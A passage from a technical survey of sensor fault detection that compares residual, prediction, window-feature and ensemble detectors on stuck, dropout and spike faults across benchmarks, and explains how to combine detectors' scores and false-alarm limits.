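- The smoothing has a half-life of five minutes, and a fault that lasts one minute appears in only five windows. Starting from near zero, the smoothed residual reaches about half its full value in that time, so the fault needs a residual about twice the largest clean one.

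### Finding the sensor at fault

As with reconstruction errors, the residuals of two thermometers can't show which one is faulty. If A is stuck at 0 and B correctly reads 2, A is 4.1 deviations from its estimate. B is further from its own estimate, at 4.6 deviations, because that estimate uses A's faulty reading.

Suppose a third thermometer, C, has the same correlations and also reads 2. The table shows the residuals, in deviations, when each thermometer is estimated from the others that aren't hidden.

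| Inputs | A (reads 0) | B (reads 2) | C (reads 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None hidden | 4.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| A hidden | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B hidden | 4.1 | – | 4.6 |

If hiding sensor A makes the remaining readings agree and hiding sensor B doesn't, A is probably the faulty one. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) describes a similar test for truck sensors. The test estimates a suspect sensor's healthy value from engine speed, torque and one other sensor. That estimate then replaces the suspect's reading in a second model, which predicts a third sensor. If the prediction improves, that is evidence that the suspect is faulty. The second model doesn't use the sensor that helped produce the estimate, so the test doesn't check that sensor against itself.

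### Predicting the result of an action

Engineers have long used this kind of prediction in the Kalman filter, which estimates the state of a moving system by combining a model of its motion with sensor readings. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual fault score as

z̃ᵀ S⁻¹ z̃,

where z̃ is the residual between readings and prediction, and S is its expected covariance. Like the squared Mahalanobis distance, the score follows a chi-squared distribution if the model is correct. The filter can reject readings beyond a chosen limit, which keeps them out of its next prediction. A moving average of each sensor's scores can also reveal slow deterioration.

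Where no good equations exist, a neural network can learn the motion from clean recordings. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which scores each step like this:

1. Five networks, each trained on a different resample of the clean data, receive the current state and action.
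2. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for every variable in the next state.
3. The software draws 200 possible next states from each network's prediction, or 1,000 in total.
4. It calculates the mean squared difference between each of these and the state that the sensors report.
5. The score is the smallest of the 1,000 differences.

Haider and colleagues compared the minimum with the mean, median and maximum, and the minimum worked best. With the minimum, one accurate prediction is enough to accept a step as normal, which suits systems where the same action can have several normal results.

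With enough draws, though, one of them would land close to almost any observation. Haider and colleagues didn't have this problem with 1,000 draws in their robot simulations, where states had up to 23 variables. But for a single sensor, the furthest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is usually about 3.2 standard deviations from the centre on each side, and a draw nearly always lands close to any reading inside that range. For thermometer A alone, PEDM would therefore work much like an alarm set at 3.2 standard deviations.

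The spread of the networks' predictions was a weaker score than their error. When Haider and colleagues changed a simulated robot's mass, forces or actions, the spread had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.74 on four tasks, compared with 0.85 to 0.96 for the smallest error. They suspect that the networks often made the same wrong prediction with confidence. The spread doesn't use the observed next state, so it can't reveal such a mistake.

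The usual alarm threshold for PEDM is the largest score on clean data held back from training. Adding clean data can raise this maximum but never lower it, so a longer recording can make the detector less sensitive. Mittag and colleagues attribute PEDM's late alarms in OOD-RL-Bench to this threshold, although PEDM otherwise ranked the faulty steps well.

A model of this kind can detect delayed observations, which look normal one at a time, because an old state doesn't fit the latest action. But knowing the action may add little on average. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared another prediction detector with and without the action as input, using six simulated tasks and four disturbances, one of which was sensor dropout. Including the action raised the average AUROC by only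 0.010 but shortened the detection delay by six steps.

Averaging the score over 20 steps helped more, raising the AUROC by 0.040 at the middle severity. The action may have added little because of the test design. Each task used a trained controller that chose most actions from the current state, so a model given the state could largely predict the action.

### When the other information is missing or wrong

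If no other sensor is related to sensor A and no action affects it, the best estimate of A that doesn't use its own past is its training mean. The residual is then the distance from that mean, and a value stuck within the normal range goes undetected. A larger network doesn't help because the other inputs contain no information about A.

Prediction can also miss the shared failures described earlier. A's residual is 0.2 deviations when both thermometers freeze at 18 °C and 2.3 when both read 40 °C, both below the alarm limit. Possenti and colleagues warn of similar problems in cars, where software can freeze or delay data before the system combines the sensor data. Calibration faults can also misalign measured positions while each sensor appears to work normally.

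A virtual sensor doesn't provide an independent check either. Brandt and colleagues point out that it inherits the failures of the physical sensors it takes input from. Comparing A with a virtual thermometer that uses A can therefore hide the fault.

Faulty readings can also distort later estimates. In the heater example, each estimate starts from the frozen 18.0 °C, so the residual stays at 0.5 °C however far the room has warmed. A detector could instead start from a reading taken ten minutes ago and predict the whole interval without using new readings. If the fault began just after that starting point, the residual would reach 5 °C. But once the fault is more than ten minutes old, the starting point is faulty too, and the residual stops growing.

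### Sensor fault or real change

Suppose someone opens a window beside A, so that A correctly reads 18 °C while B correctly reads 22 °C. A's residual is 4.4 deviations, the same as for the frozen thermometer at minute 6. These two readings aren't enough for a model trained on both thermometers to distinguish a fault in A from a real drop in temperature. A third thermometer near A or a record of whether the window is open would help. PEDM has the same limitation because its score can rise when either a robot's sensor or its motor fails.

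*Reconstruction-Based Diagnosis through Gödel-Regularized Virtual Observability* (Niggemann, Ehrhardt and Diedrich, 2026) studies how virtual sensors can help locate faults. In its method, ReDiVO, experts list the possible faults and the variables that each one should affect first. A network trained on normal data then estimates any of these variables that no sensor measures.

The same network also predicts each variable's value, starting from an earlier moment and using no new measurements. If the current value and the prediction stay further apart than their error ranges allow, the software records a symptom. The earliest symptom indicates the cause.

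Most of their tests used faults in the plant and not in its sensors. All the systems were simulated.

| System | Location of the faults | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Modular process plant | plant: pumps | right pump in 29 of 30 recordings |
| Artificial systems with six components | plant: weakened actuators, extra outflow | right cause alone in 65% or 72% of recordings, depending on how many measurements were hidden |
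| Tennessee Eastman chemical process | plant: process faults, such as a sticking valve | right cause among the earliest symptoms in 60% of cases |
| Conveyor system | sensors: wrong calibration of the reported speed | right conveyor in 12 of 15 cases |

The conveyor test comes closest to the faults considered here, although a calibration error is not a stuck value, dropout or spike. ReDiVO identified both the conveyor and the fault type in only 4 of 15 cases. Niggemann and colleagues explain that a speed-calibration fault has the same symptoms as a motor fault. An operator would know which conveyor to inspect but often not whether to repair its motor or sensor.

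Normal changes can cause false alarms too. ReDiVO raised an alarm in two of the six healthy recordings from the modular plant, and in the artificial systems, early false symptoms often appeared when the system switched operating modes. Niggemann and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction may start from data the fault has already affected.

Longer-lasting changes can make an alarm threshold useless. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested five residual detectors on recordings from industrial control systems that contained attacks. They set the threshold so that 1% of normal training data exceeded it. On later normal data from a water-treatment system, four detectors exceeded it 78% to 80% of the time, and the fifth only 1.3% of the time.

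One remedy is to recalculate what counts as normal from recent residuals. Shi and colleagues did this every hour using a 12-hour window, and paused the updates when there were many alarms. This raised the AUROC in 4 of 15 combinations of detector and data set and lowered it in the other 11. Updating only in the cases where the residuals had stayed far above their normal level gave an average AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.759 for updating in all 15 cases and 0.751 for a fixed reference.

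Updates can also cause a long attack to be treated as normal, and pausing them didn't always prevent this. A frozen sensor poses the same risk. If its residuals are too small to pause the updates, the window will contain almost only faulty readings after about half a day.

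## Comparisons of detectors on the same injected faults

The detectors described so far are hard to rank because most studies used their own data, faults and alarm limits. A few have run several detectors on the same faults. The broadest of these is OOD-RL-Bench, the lunar-lander benchmark that Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026.

### Eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander

A trained controller lands the craft using eight variables: two each for position, speed, tilt and its rate of change, and leg contact. At each step it fires one of three engines or none. The test works as follows:

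1. Mittag and colleagues record 30 clean flights of up to 500 steps and fit all eight detectors to them.
2. For each of nine faults, they record 20 more flights, with the fault starting at step 166.
3. For each faulty flight, they also keep a clean flight with the same random seed.
4. Every detector scores both flights.

Five of the faults change the recorded observations after the flight has ended. The other four act on the engines or the craft's motion during the flight, so the controller responds to them.

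The clean flights are needed because the lander starts in the air and ends on the ground, so its later steps differ from its earlier ones even without a fault. If a test compared scores after step 166 with scores before it, a detector that only counted steps would have an AUROC of 1.

To measure this effect, Mittag and colleagues scored clean flights as if a fault had begun at step 166. One detector measures how fast a flight diverges from the most similar stretch of clean flight, a quantity related to the Lyapunov exponent. Its AUROC was 0.812, even though there was no fault. Five other detectors had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. Kernel density had an AUROC of only 0.376 because its scores tended to fall late in a clean flight, so a before-and-after comparison would make it look worse than it is.

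The main results therefore compare the faulty flight's scores from step 166 onwards with the clean flight's scores over the same steps. With this comparison, the step counter would have an AUROC of 0.5. The Lyapunov detector's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, and that of PEDM, the ensemble that predicts the result of each action, fell from 0.935 to 0.874.

An operator has no clean copy of a faulty flight, so this method works only for testing. With the four faults that act during the flight, the faulty and clean flights soon follow different paths, so a detector can score well just because the lander has ended up somewhere unusual.

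### Results by fault

The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The first five rows are faults in the observations.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in every variable | window features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Dropout, with zeros as substitutes | window features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Some variables shuffled across time | window features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
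| Sudden shift and wider spread | kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
| Stuck actuator | kernel density | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
| Enlarged movements | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Enlarged movements, main engine only | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |
| Movements that grow gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |

PEDM never raised an alarm for the fault tied to the main engine, so its delay for that fault counts as about 334 steps, the value for any missed fault.

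The dropout result is excellent, but the injected dropout is easy to detect. At severity s, the software sets each variable to zero with probability 0.8s, independently at each step, so the variable flickers between its true value and zero. At a severity of 0.8, it would be zero 64% of the time, in runs that last 2.8 steps on average. Features such as the variance and range of a window respond strongly to these jumps. The result does not test detection of a sensor that goes silent for 300 steps, which would produce one jump and then a flat line.

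Weak dropouts may also be harder to detect. At a severity of 0.1, about half of all steps would contain no altered variable. Mittag and colleagues published results at different severities only for enlarged movements. For these, PEDM's AUROC rose from 0.608 at a severity of 0.1 to 0.927 at 0.8, and its FPR95 fell from 69.5% to 17.0%.

Delayed observations, which are valid states from up to ten steps earlier, were much harder to detect. PEDM had an FPR95 of 84.6%, close to the 95% expected from a detector with no information, and usually raised its alarm very late or never. Window features raised an alarm after 72.6 steps on average, but their AUROC was 0.533, so those alarms probably had little to do with the fault.

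This fault is also the benchmark's closest match to a frozen sensor. If all eight variables froze, the observation would fall one step further behind at each step, so the first ten steps would resemble the delays that most detectors missed. After that, the repeated values should make the freeze easier to detect with window features.

The stuck actuator in the table keeps repeating an engine command, and kernel density detects the unusual states that the lander then reaches. This fault differs from a stuck sensor, which could also push a real craft off course. The benchmark would not show that effect because it alters observations only after the flight.

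### Average rankings and late alarms

These are the averages over all nine faults.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Window features | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |
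| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74.2% | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 80.6% | 145.5 |

PEDM has the highest AUROC but the longest delay, because its alarm limit is high. Even on the fault it caught fastest, its average delay was 115 steps. On enlarged movements, window features had nearly the same AUROC as PEDM (0.899 against 0.927) but raised the alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM. A lower limit would speed up PEDM's alarms but cause more false ones.

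Four of the nine faults are not sensor faults, so these averages can't be used to rank detectors on sensor faults alone. The paper has no full table of detectors by fault, but it gives PEDM's AUROC on four faults and its overall average. These determine PEDM's total for the other five faults, which include dropout. PEDM can score no higher than the best detector on each of those five, so its AUROC on dropout must be at least 0.82.

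By the same reasoning, PEDM's average over the five observation faults is between 0.90 and 0.94, and the average for window features is between 0.89 and 0.91. PEDM is probably still slightly ahead, mainly because it scores better on delayed observations. For noise, dropout and shuffled variables, window features are the better choice because they are at least as accurate and much faster.

All these figures come from one simulated craft with one controller, but earlier work gives some support for window features. In 2024 Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues introduced DEXTER, which extracts features from an agent's observations over time and scores them with isolation forests. An isolation forest splits the data at random and gives high scores to points that a few splits can separate from the rest. DEXTER outperformed both leading OOD detectors for such agents and statistical methods for finding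 sudden changes.

### Weather, heart and satellite recordings

Luna, Rigo and colleagues (2026) tested faults closer to those of interest here. They used *SensorWF*, a software framework for analysing sensor data, to compare five detectors on three kinds of recording. One kind was weather data, with 14 channels recorded every ten minutes, from which they used seven half-year stretches. They injected six faults: a stuck sensor, a burst of spikes, a dropout, drift, a scaling error and a reversed sign.

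Each detector learned from the first 60% of a recording, and the injected faults were in the rest. The local outlier factor compares how sparse the training data are around an input and around its neighbours. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | Weather | Heart signals | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.835 | 0.915 | 0.772 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.737 | 0.918 | 0.549 |
| Isolation forest | 0.720 | 0.880 | 0.564 |
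| Z-score | 0.681 | 0.785 | 0.610 |
| Rolling z-score | 0.536 | 0.487 | 0.597 |

Luna and colleagues report only averages over fault types, so the autoencoder could have done poorly on stuck sensors despite its average of 0.835. The rolling z-score may have done badly because it compares each reading with recent ones. When a fault lasts long enough, those recent readings are faulty too, so new faulty readings look normal.

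The autoencoder's result is also consistent with the earlier finding that autoencoders can rebuild flat signals. These detectors received the readings and features computed from each channel, including the change between readings and the standard deviation over a rolling window, which is four hours long in the weather data. A frozen channel has a standard deviation of zero, which may be unusual enough to raise the reconstruction error.

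The framework also contains a simple test for stuck sensors, which for weather data looks for windows with at most three distinct values. Luna and colleagues use it to check data quality but did not include it in the comparison. It would have been a useful baseline, because a repetition test might beat all five detectors at finding stuck sensors.

The amount of training data affected the rankings. The satellite recording had only 333 time steps, which left about 200 for training on 122 channels. The local outlier factor and the isolation forest came second and third on the weather data but were the two worst detectors on the satellite data.

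Luna and colleagues made easy, medium and hard versions of each fault by changing its size, its duration and the number of affected channels together. Faults were larger in the easy tier and longer in the hard tier. This scaling makes sense for noise or drift, but a longer freeze gives a repetition test more evidence, so a stuck sensor may be easier to find in the hard tier than in the easy one.

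The choice of performance measure can reverse the order of the difficulty tiers. On the heart signals, the autoencoder's AUROC fell from 0.943 for easy faults to 0.876 for hard ones, but the area under its precision-recall curve rose from 0.762 to 0.888. This area summarises what share of alarms are correct as the detector catches more faults. It goes up when faulty readings make up more of the data, as they do when faults last longer.

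A high AUROC also didn't guarantee a usable alarm. At its chosen limit, the autoencoder caught 81% of faulty readings in the easy tier and 66% in the hard tier, but also flagged 7 to 9% of healthy readings. At about 51 readings a second, that is roughly four false flags a second.

Longer windows helped every detector in a separate test on five heart recordings. When the window grew from 15 to 100 readings (about 0.3 to 2 seconds), the isolation forest's AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.816 and the local outlier factor's from 0.854 to 0.876. These figures are again averages over all faults, so they don't show whether longer windows made brief faults harder to find.

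### A frozen sensor on a satellite

ATSADBench reports frozen values separately. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated a satellite that controls its orientation with gyroscopes and star sensors, which measure direction from the positions of stars. Each run had 1,500 seconds of normal operation followed by 500 seconds with a fault. In the frozen-value tests, the sensor repeated the reading it gave when the fault began.

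One comparison covered three detectors trained on normal data and two large language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, without such training. The language models either marked the abnormal numbers in a list or forecast the next readings, with the forecast error used as the anomaly score. The table gives F1 for frozen values. Half of the test readings were faulty, so a detector that flagged every reading would have an F1 of 0.67.

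| Detector | One channel | Several channels, backup sensor frozen | Several channels, active sensor frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCAD, forecasts | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| TFMAE, scores each reading | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Sub-Adjacent, scores each reading | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3, marks readings | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3, forecasts | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3, marks readings | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
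| DeepSeek-V3, forecasts | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Constant alarm | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

GCAD went from worst to best when it could use several channels. With only one, it forecast each reading from the previous 30, which is easy when the value is frozen, as the thermometer example showed. With several channels, the frozen sensor's readings were inconsistent with the others.

GCAD scored lower when the frozen sensor was active. In that case, the control system acts on the false reading, which changes the other channels too. Liu and colleagues warn that a missed freeze in a star sensor can cause continuous thruster firing, so a freeze in an active sensor is also more dangerous to miss.

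Qwen3 did well on a single channel, but on several channels it did worse than a detector that always raises an alarm. Liu and colleagues found that the language models often mistook normal changes in other channels for faults. When marking readings, the models also saw 500 readings at a time for one channel but only 10 for several channels. Those 10 readings cover five seconds, which leaves little time for a freeze to stand out. Both models are well over a year old, so newer ones may do better.

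The alarm delays are harder to compare because Liu and colleagues count them in windows. Successive windows started 50 seconds apart when the models marked readings in one channel and 2.5 seconds apart when they forecast several channels, so a delay of two windows can mean 100 seconds or 5 seconds.

Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3 on a real gyroscope fault that damaged a satellite in July 2022. Its alarms began at the right time, but it gave two false alarms before that. Adding an example of normal data to the prompt removed the false alarms and gave an F1 of 0.94, which is encouraging, though the test covers only one event.

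### Rain gauges stuck at zero

A blocked rain gauge reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading, so a range test cannot find the fault. A repetition test would raise an alarm in every dry spell. Tematelewo, Kaburia and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, compared methods that check each gauge against its neighbours. They used daily totals from 81 stations in Oklahoma and 23 in Kenya, and simulated blockages by setting a gauge to zero from a chosen day until the end of the year.

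The simplest method takes the median rainfall at neighbouring stations and counts the wet days on which the gauge reports nothing. Kernel regression replaces the median with an average that gives more weight to closer stations. A conditional mixture model learns from past data how likely rain is at the gauge and how much to expect, given the rain at up to five neighbours.

The table gives the shortest average delay in days when at most 20% of alarms were false and the method missed at most 5% of blocked gauges. A dash means that no setting met both limits.

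| Method | Oklahoma, 5% blocked | Oklahoma, 20% blocked | Kenya, 5% blocked | Kenya, 20% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 10 | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| Kernel regression | 16 | 15 | 70 | 60 |
| Median of neighbours | 50 | 55 | 130 | – |

These delays are approximate because other figures in the thesis differ from them. The table omits a fourth method, a joint Gaussian model, because the differences are largest for it.

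Even the best method took at least ten days to detect a blocked gauge, because the fault shows only when it rains nearby. Kenya has fewer stations, and its rain is less frequent and more local, so evidence builds up more slowly there. Distance also slowed detection in Oklahoma, where kernel regression took about two thirds longer when the software ignored all neighbours within 30 km.

The mixture model was usually fastest, but it needs about a year of past data from the gauge and its neighbours. Roughly half of the stations in TAHMO, the African network that supplied the Kenyan data, don't have that much. The model also can't run if any neighbour's reading is missing, which stops more than half of the models from running on a typical day. Kernel regression can still run when readings are missing because it leaves out those stations.

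All these methods have trouble when neighbouring gauges fail together. If more than half of a gauge's neighbours are blocked, their median is zero, so the software records a dry day and misses the fault.

### Spikes, failing batteries and missing data

Sharma and colleagues compared their simple rules with three other methods. The first used linear regression to predict a sensor's readings from those of a neighbouring sensor. The second used a seasonal forecasting model called ARIMA to predict them from the sensor's own past readings, including the one at the same time the day before. The third used a hidden Markov model trained on labelled examples to distinguish normal from faulty states.

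On injected spikes, the neighbour regression performed much like the SHORT rule. It raised no false alarms but missed many small spikes. The hidden Markov model missed fewer but raised some false alarms for the smallest ones. ARIMA caught most spikes of 5 or 10 times the reading but raised many more false alarms. Its test used air temperature instead of chlorophyll, so this comparison is less direct.

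The results were different on real spikes recorded at 64 weather stations over six months. Sharma and colleagues had identified these spikes by eye and with the SHORT rule, so they couldn't use them to test that rule.

| Method | Spikes caught | Healthy readings flagged, as a share of all readings |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, one reading ahead | 96.7% | 0.02% |
| ARIMA, up to an hour ahead | 76.7% | 3% |
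| Regression on a neighbour | 69.8% | 0.01% |
| Hidden Markov model | 35.3% | under 0.01% |

Only about 0.01% of readings were spikes, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real spikes. The one-step forecast gave about two false alarms for every real spike, while the hour-ahead forecast gave about 300.

Detecting longer faults requires forecasting further ahead. In a Berkeley laboratory, failing batteries made temperature sensors report a mixture of noisy and constant values for days. A forecast 24 hours ahead caught 90% of the faulty readings on the first day but only about a third overall, because after a day the forecasts started from readings that were already faulty. The neighbour regression did not help, because the batteries all ran out at about the same time.

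Dropouts can also disable the detectors that look for other faults. ARIMA needs the previous reading and two readings from the day before to predict the next one. If half of all readings go missing at random, all three are available only an eighth of the time. The Great Duck Island data had so many missing readings that Sharma and colleagues could use neither ARIMA nor the hidden Markov model. The SHORT rule and the neighbour regression still worked.

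### Differences between channels and severities

A detector's results can also vary widely within one installation. *Smart Sensing for Safer Bridges* (2026) describes a test on three channels from a real bridge, each with 18 injected faults: spikes, short events and level shifts at three strengths (moderate, strong and extreme).

| Channel | Signal processing | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
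| 2 | 6 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| 3 | 1 of 18 | 13 of 18 |

The isolation forest found every fault on one channel and none on another, even though a third of the faults were extremely strong. A test on a single channel could have made it look perfect or useless. These counts don't include false alarms, so we can't tell from them which method is better overall.

The best detector may also depend on how severe the anomaly is. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (Tan, Minn and colleagues, 2025) tested five unsupervised methods on simulated engine failures, sensor failures and strong wind. K-means clustering worked well on obvious anomalies, while a support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, worked well on milder ones.

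### Detector families by fault type

No study has tested all the main families of detector on stuck values, dropouts and spikes at several severities, so the table combines measurements from different systems with calculations from earlier sections. "Measured" means that a study tested that kind of fault, "derived" means that the result follows from a worked example, and "unknown" means that neither is available. Unless noted otherwise, one sensor fails and the others work normally.

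| Detector family | Stuck at an ordinary value | Stuck far out of range | Dropout | Short fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range and rate tests | missed (derived) | caught (derived) | depends on the substitute value (derived) | large spikes caught, many small ones missed (measured) |
| Repetition test | caught if healthy readings vary (derived) | caught (derived) | caught if one substitute repeats (derived) | missed (derived) |
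| Window features | caught if the features include variance and healthy readings vary (derived) | caught (derived) | flickering zeros caught (measured) | caught with kurtosis (derived) |
| Distance and density | often missed (derived) | caught (derived) | depends on the substitute value (derived) | caught if large enough (derived) |
| Scores from the monitored network | can be missed (derived) | can be missed after per-window normalisation (derived) | unknown | weakened by per-window normalisation (derived) |
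| Ensemble disagreement | depends on how members weight the sensors (derived) | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Reconstruction error | often missed (measured) | caught if other sensors disagree (derived) | mixed results (measured) | large spikes caught (measured) |
| Prediction from the sensor's own past | missed (measured) | jump caught, later readings often missed (derived) | repeated last value missed (derived) | most caught (measured) |
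| Prediction from other sensors | caught once the others move (measured) | caught (derived) | silent sensors caught less reliably than drift (measured) | about 70% of real spikes caught in one network (measured) |
| Prediction from actions | caught if the action should change the reading (derived) | jump caught (derived) | flickering zeros ranked well, but alarms late (measured) | large spikes caught (derived) |

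## Combining detectors that catch different faults

Each detector family in the table above misses some faults, but different families miss different ones. In OOD-RL-Bench, for example, window features did best on dropouts and PEDM did best on delayed observations. Engineers can therefore catch more faults by running several detectors together, although each one adds false alarms.

*Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, 2013) describes a case where one kind of check was not enough. In 2005, the level gauge on a fuel tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England stuck at one reading. Its alarms never sounded because that reading never crossed their limits. A separate high-level switch also failed, the tank overflowed, and the explosions injured 43 people. Comparing the gauge reading with the flow of fuel into the tank could have revealed the fault.

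### Why averaging can hide a fault

Suppose ten independent detectors each produce scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean data. A fault raises one score by 5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average score rises by only 0.5, which is 1.6 times its standard deviation. The table compares a limit on the average with a limit on the largest score, both set to a false-alarm rate of 1%.

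| Effect of the fault | Caught by the average | Caught by the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One score rises by 5 | 23% | 97% |
| All ten scores rise by 1 | 80% | 17% |

Averaging works better when a fault affects every detector slightly. A fault in a single sensor is often more like the case in the first row, because many detectors barely respond to it.

Scores can also cancel out when they are added. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two independent scores. If a fault raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1, their sum has the same distribution as on clean data, so no threshold on the sum can detect the fault. A stuck sensor can have this effect, since it may raise a score based on the difference from other sensors and lower one based on reconstruction error.

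*LEAP* (2026), a time-series detector that adds several scores together, shows that combining them can hurt or help. On one recording, the combination reached 0.267 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while one of its components reached 0.330 alone. On another, adding a weak component that reached only 0.110 helped raise the combined result to 0.729.

### A common scale from clean data

Engineers have to make detectors' scores comparable before combining them. A Mahalanobis distance of 12 and a reconstruction error of 0.3, for example, have no common unit. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) converts the scores to p-values, because rescaling them all to the same minimum and maximum would still leave their distributions with different shapes.

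A p-value here is roughly the share of clean inputs that score at least as high as the new one. With n clean inputs held back from training, Magesh and colleagues calculate it as

p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high) / (1 + n).

If 4 of 999 clean windows score at least as high as the new window, p is 0.005. Detectors that give low scores to stuck signals need a second p-value for unusually low scores.

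*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) lists several ways to combine p-values. Fisher's method adds up their logarithms:

F = −2 Σ ln pᵢ.

Like an average, Fisher's method can hide a single strong result. If one of ten detectors has a p-value of 0.0001 and the others have 0.5, its statistic F is 30.9. The 1% limit for ten independent detectors is 37.6, so the method raises no alarm. Bonferroni's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of detectors, which gives 0.001. This is below 0.01, so it raises the alarm.

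With n clean samples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so strict limits need a lot of clean data. If three detectors each make one decision a second and equally split a limit of one false alarm a day, each needs p-values as low as 1 in 259,200. This takes at least three days of clean recordings, and more if successive readings are similar.

### How false alarms add up

If three independent detectors each have a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. At one decision a second, a single detector would raise 864 false alarms a day, and a system that raises an alarm whenever any of the three does would raise about 2,566.

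Setting each of the three detectors to a false alarm rate of one third of a percent keeps the combined rate at or below 1%, even if the detectors aren't independent. If they are independent, the combined rate is 0.997%. If they always raise false alarms together, it is only 0.33%, so engineers could allow each detector a higher rate.

Stricter limits also miss more faults. For scores that follow a bell curve, the limit rises from 2.33 to 2.71 standard deviations, so a fault that raises the score by 3 standard deviations is caught 61% of the time instead of 75%. The detectors don't need equal shares of the allowed false alarms. A timestamp test that almost never raises a false alarm needs only a tiny share, which leaves more for the other detectors.

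Magesh and colleagues use a method that also takes account of several moderately unusual scores. It sorts the K p-values and raises an alarm if, for any i, the i-th smallest is at most

αi/(CK), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

α is the accepted false-alarm rate, and ε is a safety margin for having limited clean data. For three detectors with α = 1%, ignoring ε, the limits are 0.18%, 0.36% and 0.55%. An alarm based on a single detector requires stronger evidence than under Bonferroni's method, but three p-values of 0.5% are together enough to raise an alarm.

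Magesh and colleagues tested this method on 9 or 11 scores from image classifiers. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it detected 95% to 100% of unfamiliar images, depending on the data sets and the network. Voting, which raised an alarm when at least half of the scores exceeded their limits, detected 77% to 97%.

### One alarm or agreement

Raising an alarm when any detector fires catches the most faults, but it also includes every detector's false alarms. Requiring all the detectors to agree gives the fewest false alarms but misses the most faults. Sharma and colleagues tested both rules on the real spikes from 64 weather stations.

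| Method | Spikes caught | Healthy readings flagged, as a share of all readings |
|---|---|---|
| One-step forecast alone | 96.7% | 0.02% |
| Any method fires | 98.9% | 3% |
| All methods agree | 25% | under 0.01% |

All the methods combined caught only 2.2 percentage points more spikes than the best one alone, but raised about 150 times as many false alarms. Nearly all the false alarms came from the hour-ahead forecast, which flagged 3% by itself. Leaving that method out or giving it a stricter limit would have been better.

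*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, found the same problem. Taking the maximum of five detectors' scores gave an accuracy of 71.9%, while averaging them gave 87.1%. One detector flagged 396 real images as AI-generated, and the maximum repeated all of these errors. Calibrating each detector on real images first should reduce this problem.

Whether a second detector is worth the extra false alarms can also depend on the system. *ReAP* (2026) monitors robots with two models, one that recognises visible failures and one that predicts failures from the planned action. The table shows failures caught, with false alarms in brackets.

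| Robot controller | Failures in the test | Predictor alone | Recogniser alone | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75 | 58 (13) | 45 (14) | 62 (21) | 41 (6) |
| π0 | 60 | 42 (2) | 47 (2) | 51 (3) | 38 (1) |

Adding the recogniser to the predictor caught four more failures for OpenVLA but caused eight more false alarms. For π0, it caught nine more failures with only one more false alarm. These were failed tasks, not sensor faults, but comparing added detections with added false alarms would also show whether a new sensor test is worth adding.

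### Waiting for several alarms in a row

Raising an alarm only after a detector has fired several times in a row also reduces false alarms. The table assumes one decision a second, a false-alarm rate of 1%, and errors that are independent from one second to the next.

| Alarms required in a row | False alarms | Fault that raises one score only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 864 a day | caught |
| 2 | 8.6 a day | missed |
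| 3 | one in 12 days | missed |

A rule that requires two alarms will miss a one-sample short fault of any size, unless the fault affects more than one score. The rate test can still catch this fault because a spike triggers it twice, but it would miss a jump to a distant stuck value, which triggers it only once.

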